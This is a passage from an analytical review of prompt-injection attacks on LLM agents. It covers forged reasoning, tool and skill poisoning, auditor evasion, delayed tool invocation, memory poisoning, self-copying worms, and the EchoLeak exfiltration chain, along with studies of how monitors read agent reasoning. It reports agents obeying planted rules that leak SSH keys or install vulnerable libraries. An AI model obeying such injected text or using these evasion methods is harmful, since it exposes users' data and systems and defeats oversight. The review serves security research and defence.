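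The main advantage for the attacker is that the same text can work against many applications, because each victim supplies the details. However, the attacker has less control, since the model may misjudge what is valuable or choose an action that fails, and each extra step gives it another chance to refuse. A developer can limit the damage by restricting the application's permissions, even without knowing what plan the model might produce. A more capable model would probably find more of what those permissions let it access.

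### Whether reasoning protects a model

Reasoning can also be a defense, because it gives a model time to detect that an instruction came from a web page and not from the user. Earlier research found that reasoning can make models safer and that more computation before answering can make them harder to attack.

*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu et al., 2026) compared the same agents with reasoning switched on and off on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while some of the text they read contains planted instructions. Reasoning lowered the attacks' success rate against Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, but raised it against Llama-3.1-Nemotron and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Nemotron, the settings that control randomness were identical in both modes, so they cannot explain the increase.

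To find out when an agent decides to obey, the researchers replayed each task up to the moment when the agent read the injection, then let it continue several times from that point. Let p(s) be the probability that the agent obeys from starting situation s, and let ȳ be the overall rate of obedience. They calculated

V = Var[p(s)] / (ȳ(1 − ȳ))

V is 1 if the agent always obeys the injection in some situations and never in the others, so the outcome is settled as soon as the agent reads it. V is 0 if the agent obeys equally often in every situation. If there are two equally common situations, obedience rates of 98% and 2% would give a V of about 0.92, and rates of 90% and 10% would give 0.64.

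For the smaller of two Qwen3 models, V was 0.91 without reasoning and 0.62 with it. The share of situations in which repeated runs ended differently was 7% without reasoning and 28% with it. This helps to explain why reasoning can lead an agent either to obey or not to obey. Reasoning reopens a decision that the model would otherwise have made on reading the text.

Whether a reasoning model resists these attacks seems to depend heavily on its training. Wallace and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on fake chain-of-thought attacks. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, resisted 5.2% of them, while GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained on attacks by GPT-Red, resisted 95.9%. Both models used a high level of reasoning, so the presence or absence of reasoning cannot explain this very large gap. However, OpenAI produced these figures itself, using attacks from its own attacking model, and the two models differ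 in more than this training.

In one of OpenAI's published examples, a planted passage written in the style of a model's thoughts contained a request to put false payment details in a PDF about a children's sports camp. GPT-5.1 reasoned that it was appropriate to include them, while GPT-5.6 identified the passage as a malicious injection and ignored it. A model can also notice that a text is unusual and still follow it. In another example, GPT-5.4 referred in its reasoning to a "harness injection" and decided to follow it, apparently because the planted text was presented as coming from the software running the agent.

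Reasoning therefore seems to help when a model has learned to use it to check where an instruction came from. It helps less, and may do harm, when the model builds on premises supplied by the attacker. All six models attacked with CoT Forgery were reasoning models with nearly perfect scores on standard safety tests, so reasoning ability alone did not protect them. Jia and colleagues' comparison can't show whether switching reasoning off would have helped, because none of their attacks forged the agent's thoughts. Those attacks imitated a user's message or told the agent to ignore its instructions.

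Reasoning gives the developer something to monitor, even where it makes an agent easier to hijack. When the Qwen3 agent ran without reasoning, it acted in the same step in which it read the injection in 29% of the successful banking attacks, leaving a monitor almost no time to react. With reasoning, the agent decided gradually. On the banking tasks, the first 30% of the chain of thought determined about 36% of what was still undecided after the agent had read the injection, and the first 70% determined about 62%.

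Reading that reasoning well is harder. Jia and colleagues expected even weak monitoring models to predict fairly well, from the first 30% of the reasoning, which runs would end with the agent obeying. They predicted a score of 0.70, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, but the weak monitors scored 0.52 to 0.65. They then estimated the best score any monitor could get at each point by having the agent continue its unfinished reasoning several times. The weak monitors fell significantly short of that limit in all 15 comparisons, and stronger models in only 3 of 18.

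A monitor that looked ahead did even better. It let the agent continue four times from the same point and asked GPT-5 whether the resulting actions followed a planted instruction, without telling it what the instruction was. This monitor never fell significantly short of the limit. However, each check requires four extra continuations. The researchers also designed the monitor after seeing the first results, so it still needs a fresh test.

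## Attacks through tools, memory and other agents

An attacker has few ways to inject instructions into a simple chatbot except through the conversation itself. An agent also reads from tools, stored documents, its own notes and other agents, so an attacker who can't join the conversation may still be able to inject instructions through one of those sources.

Wang and colleagues treat prompts as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and retrieved documents and training data as somewhere in between. They note that most researchers trust these documents and data.

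The table lists the parts of such a system. A retrieval store is a searchable collection of documents, emails or notes. The application copies relevant passages from it into the context. A skill is an add-on package of instructions and code that helps an agent do a particular kind of task.

| Part | Who can write to it | When the model reads it | What an injection there can do |
|---|---|---|---|
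| Model | Its maker and, indirectly, anyone whose text enters the training data | In effect always, because training shapes every output | Build in a hidden trigger |
| Retrieval store | Anyone who can email the user or edit a shared document | When a request resembles the stored text | Distort an answer or leak other retrieved documents |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever supplies the tool | Before choosing any tool | Change how the agent uses that tool and others |
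| Tool results | Whoever controls what the tool fetches | After each call | Redirect the agent's next action |
| Skills | The skill's author | When the agent loads the skill | Run code and influence later tasks |
| Long-term memory | The user, the agent and sometimes outsiders whose text the agent saves | At the start of each session, or when a request resembles an entry | Affect later sessions |
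| Output display | The model | Never; the user's app displays it | Send data out or show a false link |
| Other agents | Anyone whose text has reached those agents | When they send a message or result | Use the receiving agent's tools and spread further |

Displaying a model's reply can leak private data because many apps load images from addresses in the reply. If an injection makes the model write an image address that points to the attacker's server and contains private data, the app sends that data to the attacker when it loads the image, even if the user clicks nothing.

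One attack can use several of these parts. Brodt and colleagues' review of 36 incidents and studies includes an August 2024 attack on Slack AI. The attacker needed access only to a public channel, where they posted a message. Slack's assistant retrieved the message while answering a user and leaked information from a private channel.

### Tool descriptions and skills

An agent learns what its tools do from descriptions that the application puts in its context. Under MCP, the standard for connecting models to outside tools, a program called a server supplies both the tool and its description. In tool-description poisoning, whoever runs the server hides an instruction in the description. For example, they might write in a weather tool's description that every request must include the user's recent messages.

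The agent reads tool descriptions before it chooses a tool, so a poisoned description can affect a task that has nothing to do with that tool. The user may not see the poisoned text, because an app can show a tool's name without its full description. An MCP server can also send a different description later, so a check at installation covers only the version that existed then. In Brodt and colleagues' review, the first attack involving a malicious MCP server dates from April 2025 and stole users' conversations.

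In the vendors' rankings that Damianakis and Psounis summarise, tool descriptions that arrive over MCP have no authority. But a model can't ignore them, because it has to follow a tool's description to use the tool correctly. A description can list the user's last ten messages as a required input in the same way that it lists the name of a city, so the model has to judge which requirement is reasonable.

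An attacker can use a malicious skill in two ways, because its scripts run on the user's system and its documentation enters the model's context. Users install skills from public marketplaces, where auditing programs look for malicious ones. *Proteus* (Zhou, 2026) points out weaknesses in two common kinds of auditor. Some use a language model to judge the skill, which can contain instructions that mislead the model. Others scan the code for dangerous commands but often don't check whether the documentation describes the code accurately.

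Proteus is an automated attacker that rewrites a malicious skill for up to five rounds. In each round, an auditor reports anything suspicious, an agent runs the skill in an isolated test environment, and a checker looks for harm, such as a planted secret leaving the machine. The attack succeeds only if the auditor lets the skill through and harm occurs. Proteus reads the auditor's findings and the record of the run before the next rewrite. A real attacker could get the same findings, because both auditors in the test, SkillVetter and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, are open source.

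Zhou tested each auditor with two attacking models and two target models, using 20 malicious skills per combination. Within five rounds, Proteus succeeded with 55–90% of the skills against SkillVetter and 40–80% against AI-Infra-Guard. Much of this success seems to come from feedback. In one combination, Proteus reached 85%, while an attacker that learned only whether the auditor had accepted the skill reached 42.9%. An attacker that wrote each skill in a single attempt never succeeded. However, 42.9% is impossible with 20 skills, so this comparison probably used a different number of skills.

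Changing the code as well as the documentation also seems to help attackers. PyRIT, a Microsoft red-teaming tool that rewrote only the documentation, succeeded with 5 of 20 skills against AI-Infra-Guard, while Proteus succeeded with 16. Of 57 later variants that had succeeded against AI-Infra-Guard, 50 also passed SkillVetter without further changes. A marketplace that uses AI-Infra-Guard would therefore gain little by adding SkillVetter, the weaker auditor, at least against an attacker who has already adapted to AI-Infra-Guard.

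The conditions favoured the attacker because the test environment had no defences of its own and Zhou selected the starting skills with the same method that Proteus uses to combine skills. The results are good evidence that auditing alone is not enough, but they don't show how often a malicious skill would cause harm on a system that also restricts what skills can do.

### Instructions that wait for the user

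A developer can forbid an agent to use sensitive tools while it processes untrusted text. Google's assistant, Gemini, generally follows such a rule, according to *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red. Delayed tool invocation gets around the rule with injected text that tells the model to wait for a later message from the user, which can be as ordinary as "thanks", and call the tool then. The model is now replying to the user, so the call appears to follow from the user's message. An earlier post on the blog, *Google Gemini*, traces the idea to tests from when Gemini was still called Bard.

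Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used the technique against Gemini on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. Gemini's central model, the orchestrator, planned the work and gave tasks to specialised agents for services such as Google Calendar and Google Home. Only the orchestrator could start another agent, and each agent kept its context private and returned only its output. This design should have prevented a calendar entry from controlling a smart home, but the Calendar agent returned a list of events with their titles, which the orchestrator had to read to answer the user.

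The attacker sent a meeting invitation with an instruction in its title. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, the title entered the orchestrator's context. When the user then thanked Gemini, the orchestrator started the Google Home agent, which opened the windows in the user's flat. Other versions turned on a boiler or deleted a calendar event. On Android phones, they could also open a web page that revealed the user's location or start a Zoom call that streamed video of the user. The researchers attacked only their own accounts.

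Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. The rating combines impact with likelihood, which is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. The scores cover the attacker's equipment, expertise, window of opportunity, prior knowledge and preparation time, and how much the user has to do. A higher score means an easier attack. For nearly all of the attacks, the calculation is:

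(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

A rating of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". None of the six scores measures how often Gemini follows the instruction, so the rating shows that the attack is easy to attempt, but not that it usually works. An invitation from a stranger may also never reach the calendar, depending on the user's settings.

Techzine reports that Google responded to Rehberger's earlier attacks by restricting how Gemini displays links. That closed a known way of getting data out but left delayed invocation unsolved. It also would not have stopped an attack that opens a window, because such an attack doesn't need to send data out. After Nassi and colleagues reported their attacks in February 2025, Google added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and classifiers that look for injections. The researchers estimated that such measures would reduce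 the risk to between very low and medium. Confirmation is the most direct remedy for delayed invocation, because a user's "thanks" is no longer enough to trigger the action.

### Poisoned documents and poisoned memory

An injected instruction is persistent if it survives beyond the session in which it arrived, which gives the attacker more than one opportunity. Brodt and colleagues distinguish two forms of persistence. In retrieval-dependent persistence, the instruction stays in a document, email or calendar entry and takes effect only when a request leads the application to retrieve it. In retrieval-independent persistence, the instruction is in a memory that the application adds to every new session. Their review contains nine cases of the first kind and six of the second.

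An attack can take effect sooner through an instruction in always-loaded memory, which enters the context in every session, than through a poisoned document that must first be retrieved. If a session has probability p of retrieving the document, the probability that it enters the context at least once in n sessions is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 5%, this is 64% over 20 sessions.

SpAIware, an attack Rehberger published in September 2024, was an early example of poisoned memory. ChatGPT's memory feature saves information about a user for later conversations, and OpenAI had just extended it to free and most paying users, as The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024) reports. If a user asked ChatGPT to look at a malicious website or image, instructions in it could add an entry to ChatGPT's memory. From then on, ChatGPT sent the attacker everything the user typed and every answer it gave,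 including in new conversations.

The data left through an invisible image of the kind described above. In late 2023, OpenAI had introduced a check for whether an image or link was safe to display, according to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. However, the check ran in the user's app, and Candid.Technology writes that this left the phone and macOS apps vulnerable. Rehberger tested SpAIware only on the macOS app, and TechSpot notes that it did not work on the website. OpenAI had fixed the macOS app by the time he published.

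Blocking the image stops the leak but doesn't remove the instruction from memory. Google and other developers also restricted automatic changes to memory, Techzine reports, after Rehberger made ChatGPT believe that a user was 102 years old. But Radware's *ZombieAgent*, which Brodt and colleagues date to January 2026, describes a file that wrote instructions into ChatGPT's memory when a user shared it. ChatGPT then carried out the attacker's task before answering each question. Although Radware is a security company reporting on its own attack, its demonstration suggests that untrusted content could still change ChatGPT's memory more than a year after SpAIware.

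### Poisoning a shared memory

Some agents keep a record of past requests and use the most similar ones as examples for new requests. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user can poison this kind of memory by asking questions, provided that all users share one memory. The attack, called MINJA, does not need the direct access to memory that Mao and colleagues' attacker had.

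Suppose a hospital's agent looks up patient records, and an attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a false explanation that A's data is now stored under B. The agent includes this claim in its reasoning, looks up B and saves the question and reasoning in its memory. The attacker then asks similar questions, leaving out a little more of the explanation each time. The agent retrieves its earlier records and copies their reasoning, so it continues to look up B. Eventually, the memory contains an innocent question about A followed by reasoning that leads to B. When another user asks about A, the agent retrieves this record, copies its reasoning and looks up B.

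The attack resembles CoT Forgery, except that the agent writes the false reasoning itself. Dong and colleagues tested it on a medical agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, all based on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced a malicious record, and 76.8% of later questions about the target produced the malicious reasoning. The second figure ranged from 57.0% for patient records to 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o.

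These agents started with few or no records, so there was little else to retrieve instead of the malicious ones. When the number of harmless questions from other users rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on patient records fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. For the shopping agent, it fell only from 98.9% to 97.8%. A busy hospital would have far more than 100 records, so the attack might succeed much less often there, but the shopping results show that a larger memory doesn't always protect an agent.

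Detecting the attacker's questions is also difficult. When its instructions described the trick, GPT-4o flagged 131 of 135 attacks on patient records, but with the same instructions it caught none of the attacks on the shopping agent. With a general instruction to flag anything risky, it caught 53 of 135 shopping attacks and wrongly flagged 34 of 50 harmless medical questions. Giving each user a separate memory would be a simpler defence. Dong and colleagues object that an attacker could take over someone's account, but that is much harder than asking questions as an ordinary user.

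MINJA poisons a memory, but its records take effect only when a new question resembles them, which makes the attack retrieval-dependent in Brodt and colleagues' terms. Persistence depends on how the application loads the text, not on whether it calls the text a document or a memory.

### Malicious rules in an agent's own files

Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep instructions and notes in plain text files. The agents load the main instruction files automatically and read others when the main files refer to them or the task seems to require it. "Bad Memory", by Gadgil and colleagues, tests what an agent does when one of these files already contains a malicious rule.

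The researchers created a workspace for a fictional software engineer and planted three rules, each in a different file. The first, in an automatically loaded file, required new Python programs to print the user's private SSH key, which gives access to other computers. The second, in a file of coding preferences, required the agent to install an old library version with known vulnerabilities. The third, in a file of general behaviour, told the agent to recommend an Amex credit card in any answer about finance. They then gave the agent an ordinary task, such as writing a search algorithm.

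The first figure in each cell below is the share of single sessions in which the agent followed the rule. The second is the share of separate three-session runs that ended with the rule still in the files. Each figure comes from ten trials.

| Model | Print the key | Install the old library | Recommend the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 10% / 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% / 100% | 90% / 100% | 0% / 90% |
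| GPT-5.2 | 30% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 40% / 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% / 20% | 80% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

The two figures often differ. Opus 4.7 never printed the key, but the rule survived every time because the model didn't edit the file. When it found the rule about the credit card, it warned the user and offered to delete the lines. That leaves the user in control of the files, but the rule is still there if a later session uses a weaker model. The GPT models usually deleted the rule about the key and wrote a new rule against exposing secrets.

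A low success rate can also hide a problem. GPT-5.2 never installed the old library, but it didn't recognise the instruction as malicious. In one case it moved the instruction to the main file, which has more authority, and told the user to run the installation.

An attack can also leave traces outside memory that help it later. In the three-session runs, Haiku printed the key 60% of the time in the first session and 100% of the time in the last. Gadgil and colleagues think the first program Haiku wrote made the second look like normal practice in the project. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Under the same starting conditions, Haiku had printed the key in 80% of the single sessions, so differences of 20 points can arise by chance. Similarly, no successes in ten trials is compatible with a true rate of about 25%.

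In early trials, Gadgil and colleagues found it difficult to make an agent change its own files by showing it malicious outside content, even though the workspace's standard rules told the agent to save anything useful without asking. They report no rate for these trials, and chat products with built-in memory may behave differently, as SpAIware and ZombieAgent suggest.

Attackers have other ways to reach the files. Many users copy instruction files from public repositories, which may contain a malicious rule. Gadgil and colleagues also cite a Cisco demonstration in which a malicious software package changed Claude Code's memory for all of a user's projects. Anthropic has since patched the vulnerability. Snyk, a security company, documented a campaign in which malicious skills poisoned agents' memory files. Removing the package or skill may not be enough, because its instruction can remain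 in memory.

### Injections that copy themselves

An injection can also spread to other users or agents. Morris II, a demonstration from March 2024, was an email prompt that copied itself. Brodt and colleagues report that it combined a role-play jailbreak with storage in the email assistant's retrieval database. When the assistant retrieved the malicious email to help write a message, the prompt made it include a copy in the outgoing text. The recipient's assistant then stored that copy, and the process could repeat. The prompt could also steal data or send spam.

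Brodt and colleagues point out that one successful injection can compromise many systems in this way. Whether an outbreak keeps growing depends on how many new mailboxes each infected mailbox infects on average, which a simple model can illustrate:

R = n × p × c × v

Here n is the number of emails, each with one recipient, that the assistant helps to write before someone removes the prompt. For each email, p is the probability that the assistant retrieves the malicious text, and c is the probability that it then copies the prompt intact. The share of recipients with a vulnerable assistant is v. An outbreak tends to grow if R is above 1. In an invented example with 200 emails, p at 5%, c at 50% and v at 10%, R is 0.5 and the outbreak dies out. If v is 40% instead, R is 2. A demonstration that the prompt can copy itself therefore doesn't establish how far it would spread, and the risk rises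 as more people use similar assistants.

Prompt Infection, from October 2024, spread among agents working together in one system. The prompt entered through a web page, PDF or email that one agent read, then passed between agents in their messages. This route can be faster than email because cooperating agents routinely read each other's output without waiting for a person. It can also give the attacker access to more tools. For example, an injection can pass from an agent that can only read web pages to one that can run code.

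Coding assistants offer a third route. Brodt and colleagues list AgentHopper, a worm from late 2025 that spread through Git repositories, where programmers share and update code. An infected assistant could add the worm's prompt to a repository, where other programmers' assistants could read it.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test for whether an injection can steal data from an application. The three conditions are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. In SpAIware, the private data was the user's conversations, the untrusted content came from a malicious website, and the invisible image sent the data out.

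Removing any one of the conditions should prevent this kind of theft, but a developer can easily overlook a way for data to get out. Even a list of approved web addresses can fail. In the ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, the list still included an expired domain, which attackers could buy for $5 and use to receive the data.

The trifecta concerns theft, so it doesn't cover an agent that opens a window or deletes a file. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, extends the last condition to include changes as well as communication. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties within a session:

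- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Gemini had all three when Nassi and colleagues attacked it, so the rule would have required approval before the windows opened.

An agent can satisfy the rule and still cause harm, because the rule restricts only the agent's own actions. Suppose a company's accounts department uses an assistant that reads incoming email and supplier records. It can't send or change anything, and it displays only plain text. It has the first two properties but not the third, so it satisfies the rule and avoids the trifecta. A fraudulent email could still make the assistant report that a supplier has new bank details, and an employee who believes the report could pay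 the attacker.

Removing an agent's access to private data leaves other risks. An agent that reads public bug reports and contributes code to an open-source project has the first and third properties. Brodt and colleagues cite a demonstration by the security company Trail of Bits in which an injection made GitHub Copilot add a backdoor that could pass human code review. Whether such an agent meets the rule depends on whether its developer considers the project a sensitive system.

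Memory creates a less obvious problem, because the rule applies to one session at a time. In one session, an agent might read web pages and save notes without access to private data. In the next, it might read private files and send email without visiting any outside pages. Each session appears to meet the rule, but if a web page planted an instruction in the notes, the second session has all three properties. A developer therefore has to treat memory as untrusted if any session that wrote to it had read untrusted content. The same applies to messages between agents, because an agent that only reads the web can pass an injection to one that only handles private email.

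When an agent needs all three properties, the rule falls back on human approval, which works only if the person can recognise a harmful action. In Gadgil and colleagues' experiments, the command to install the vulnerable library looked like routine setup for a coding project. Opus 4.7 ran it in nine of ten single sessions, and a busy programmer might well approve it too.

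## Attacks chained in stages

The calendar attack on Gemini needed two turns of conversation and went through two agents, and those are separate properties. A multi-step attack needs more than one model output or action to reach its goal. A vector is any channel or component an attacker can use, such as a web page, a tool description or stored memory, and a multi-vector attack enters or acts through more than one.

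An attack can be multi-step, multi-vector, both or neither. Crescendo is only multi-step, because the attacker needs several replies from the model but works entirely through chat messages. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's office assistant that became public in June 2025, is only multi-vector. It enters through an email and gets data out through an image in the assistant's answer, but it needs only one answer. The Gemini attack is both, because it enters through a calendar entry, acts through the smart-home agent and needs two turns. Goodside's translation trick from 2022 is neither.

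A monitor that compares each action with earlier ones may detect a multi-step attack, but it has nothing to compare when a single output does all the damage. Closing one channel can stop a multi-vector attack, but Crescendo takes place entirely in the chat, so closing any other channel won't stop it.

Security researchers also divide attacks into stages. A stage is one job within an attack, such as getting in, staying in or stealing data. One model output can complete several stages, so the number of stages can differ from the number of steps.

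### The promptware kill chain

Brodt and colleagues divide prompt injection attacks into a chain of seven stages, the most developed scheme of this kind. They use the term "promptware" for text, images or audio that make a model maliciously use an application's data, permissions and functions. The term excludes ordinary software exploits, such as an attack on a memory bug in a program that happens to contain a language model. They based the chain on the "cyber kill chain", which the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011 to describe how intruders break into computer networks.

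The last column below counts how many of the 36 attacks in their review include each stage, going by their own classification.

| Stage | What happens | When an attack needs it | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the context | Always | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past a limit set by its training or the application | Only if a limit would block the action | 33 |
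| Reconnaissance | The model looks for data and tools worth attacking | Only if the attacker doesn't know the application | 1 |
| Persistence | The instruction survives for later use | For command and control; otherwise optional | 17 |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions to the compromised application | Optional; requires persistence and a way to fetch text from the internet | 2 |
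| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users | Optional | 11 |
| Action on objective | The attack does its damage, such as theft or sabotage | Always | 36 |

According to Brodt and colleagues, the order of the stages can vary, and an attacker can skip stages, merge them or run several at once. Reconnaissance appears in only one case, the APwT attack on a shopping chatbot, because researchers usually build an attack for a product they have already studied.

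Without command and control, a persistent attack can only repeat what the attacker originally planted. Johann Rehberger removed that limit in October 2024 with an attack on ChatGPT called ZombAI. A malicious web page made ChatGPT save a memory entry with instructions to visit a GitHub page at the start of each new conversation and do what the page said. The attacker could then change ChatGPT's instructions by editing that page, without reaching the victim again.

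The only other case is Reprompt, which Varonis Threat Labs demonstrated against Microsoft Copilot in January 2026. It began when a user clicked a link to Copilot with a prompt built into the address. Copilot then kept fetching new prompts from the attacker's server.

Reprompt doesn't fit the rule that command and control requires persistence, because Brodt and colleagues classify its instructions as lasting for only one session. Command and control seems to require only a session that stays active long enough to fetch a second instruction. An attacker who can steer an assistant through a mailbox for an hour may not need it the next day.

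An agent that can run programs is easier for an attacker to control. In Rehberger's attacks on Claude's computer-use feature and on Devin, a coding agent, the injected text made the agent run code that installed ordinary malware, which gave the attacker remote control. The number of stages in an attack is a poor guide to how much damage it can do. Brodt and colleagues leave out whatever happens outside the model, so they count only three stages for each of Rehberger's attacks, but four for EchoLeak, which could leak data but not take over a computer.

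The scheme is more useful for examining an application. An assistant with no memory, no access to other agents and no way to send anything out gives an attacker little to do after initial access, even if it follows every injected instruction. A developer can therefore look for the stages that are easiest to block, without having to rely on catching the malicious text at the start.

### EchoLeak from email to theft

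Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files, internal websites and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can email an employee. Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, told Microsoft about the resulting vulnerability in January 2025, and Microsoft completed a fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The public CVE register lists the vulnerability as CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025) gives the discoverers' own account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

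Initial access begins with the email. Microsoft had a classifier that was supposed to keep injections away from the model, but the researchers got the email past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. The email then sat in the mailbox until an employee asked Copilot about a subject the email appeared to cover. Brodt and colleagues count this wait as retrieval-dependent persistence. The researchers made retrieval more likely by covering many subjects that employees ask about, such as leave and onboarding. Initial access was complete when Copilot retrieved the email along with genuine company documents.

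The instructions then had Copilot pick out the most sensitive information in its context. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", because text from outside the company makes the model use data from inside it. Brodt and colleagues classify it as privilege escalation.

The action on objective was to send that information out in the address of an image, which two controls should have prevented. Copilot removed outside links from its answers but missed those written in an alternative format. The user's browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request, and this service passed the data to the attacker's server. The user clicked nothing, and instructions in the email also made Copilot omit the email from its cited sources.

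Equally reasonable counts give EchoLeak anywhere from two to five stages. It has four by Brodt and colleagues' count, because it has no command and control and no lateral movement. Treating the email's wait in the mailbox as part of initial access reduces the total to three. Copilot mixes outside email with internal documents as part of its normal work, so if that is also not counted as separate privilege escalation, the total is two. But Copilot also had to find the most sensitive information itself, which looks like reconnaissance and would add a stage to any of these totals.

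*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the vulnerability's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. Both listed the attack as requiring no account and no action from the user.

Ravia presents EchoLeak as the first attack of its kind on a major AI product, but Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Rehberger's *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a close precedent in Copilot itself, a vulnerability from February 2024 in which an email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. Microsoft fixed it that July. The user had to click that link, whereas EchoLeak needed no click, which removed the user's last chance to notice something odd. That is a real advance, although Brodt and colleagues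 count four stages for both attacks.

*EchoLeak* (2025) describes the attack in its subtitle as the first "real-world" exploit of this type. The attack targeted a real product, but Microsoft reported no known exploitation, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, shows how hard such an attack can be for a victim to detect. Hidden instructions in a Gmail message made the agent find private data in the inbox and send it to the attacker's web address. The data left from OpenAI's servers, where Deep Research runs, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the theft therefore might not appear in the records of the user's browser or company computers. OpenAI fixed the problem in August 2025, again with no evidence of a campaign against real users.

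### Whether the chains are getting longer

Brodt and colleagues argue that prompt injection has grown into a new class of malware. Their main evidence is that, among the 36 attacks from February 2023 to January 2026, the later ones tend to go through more stages.

| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages | Share with four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
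| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 58% |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 71% |

The paper's totals for attacks with four or more stages are inconsistent, with at least 21 in the abstract and at least 15 in the introduction. A recount of the individual cases gives 22, 15 of them from the last period, so the introduction probably leaves out 2024. The text also describes two attacks from 2024 as having five stages, while the case list has three. These errors don't affect the argument much, but they suggest that nobody checked the counts carefully.

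Most of the growth came between 2023 and 2024, and 2023 has only three cases. The later rise, from 58% to 71%, could easily be chance with so few attacks. The longest chain has not grown since March 2024, when Morris II, the self-copying email prompt, became the first case with five stages.

The classification is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Brodt and colleagues don't report having a second person classify the cases independently, and some of their decisions are hard to reconcile. IdentityMesh, an attack on Perplexity's AI browser, entered through a GitHub issue, a post programmers use to report bugs. Brodt and colleagues classify that as retrieval-dependent persistence, but they record no persistence for an attack that also entered through a GitHub issue and made GitHub Copilot insert a backdoor.

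They also record no persistence for the poisoned web pages of 2023, although a web page stays in place and can affect every later visitor. One could argue that an email is different because it sits in a store that the assistant searches by itself, while a user has to open a web page. But if these web pages counted as persistent, two of the three attacks from 2023 would have four stages, and most of the trend would disappear. Under a stricter rule that didn't count retrieval-dependent persistence as a separate stage, the number of attacks with four or more stages would fall from 22 to 17.

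The choice of cases could also produce a trend. Brodt and colleagues call the attacks prominent but give no rule for choosing them. Twelve of the 36 are by Rehberger and three are by Nassi, one of the paper's authors. All three of Nassi's and two of Rehberger's have five stages, so these two researchers account for five of the nine longest chains. People who study long chains can be expected to demonstrate them. Researchers also gain little attention by repeating a familiar three-stage attack, so published attacks would probably become more elaborate even if criminals' attacks did not.

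### New products or new attackers

A longer chain could come from a more skilled attacker or from a product that lets an attacker do more. In early 2023, Bing Chat could read a web page and talk to the user. By 2025, assistants could also store memories, access email and run code, which made new attacks possible, such as poisoning ChatGPT's long-term memory. Seven of the 21 latest cases were attacks on coding assistants.

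The case list gives this explanation some support. Under privilege escalation, it records a plain override of the model's instructions for both the Bing Chat attack in February 2023 and IdentityMesh in 2025. The Bing Chat attack has three stages and IdentityMesh has five. The two additional stages are persistence, because the GitHub issue stayed in place, and lateral movement, because the browser could also reach the user's Gmail. The method of making the model obey had hardly changed, but the browser gave the attacker more to exploit.

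Attackers' methods have improved too. Delayed tool invocation responded to a specific defence, and EchoLeak had to get past a classifier, a link filter and a list of approved domains. Better methods therefore explain some of the extra stages, but new features seem to explain more, since persistence and lateral movement need somewhere to store text and somewhere to send it. Brodt and colleagues themselves note that targets changed as applications gained permissions.

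### Demonstrations and real losses

Nearly all the cases that the review calls studies and incidents are demonstrations by researchers. Two come with reports of lost money, and both had few stages. In November 2024, somebody used a three-stage attack to win $47,000 from Freysa, an AI agent in charge of a cryptocurrency wallet, on the 482nd attempt to talk it into a transfer. The other, a two-stage attack, used hidden text on a web page to manipulate ChatGPT's search tool. Brodt and colleagues cite a source for it that mentions a documented cryptocurrency theft.

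They also cite a theft of about $100,000 from AIXBT, a cryptocurrency bot, as an example of what promptware can do, though it isn't among the 36. According to the headline of one of their two sources, a hacker who gained access to the bot's dashboard caused the loss. If that is correct, the theft may have been an ordinary break-in and not a prompt injection.

One working demonstration is still enough to show that injected text can behave like malware, and the review contains demonstrations of spying, theft, self-copying and remote control. Brodt and colleagues' definition of promptware doesn't require a long chain, since it covers a two-stage attack that biases a search result as well as a five-stage worm. The evidence that promptware exists in their sense is good, but the evidence that attacks have steadily become more elaborate is much weaker.

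Calling these attacks "malware" is useful if it makes a company plan for what happens after an injection succeeds. The word is misleading if it suggests a program that does the same thing on every machine, since a model may follow the same injected text one time and not the next. The remedy can also differ. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own service, while conventional malware can keep spreading for years among people who haven't updated their computers.

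### Injections found in the wild

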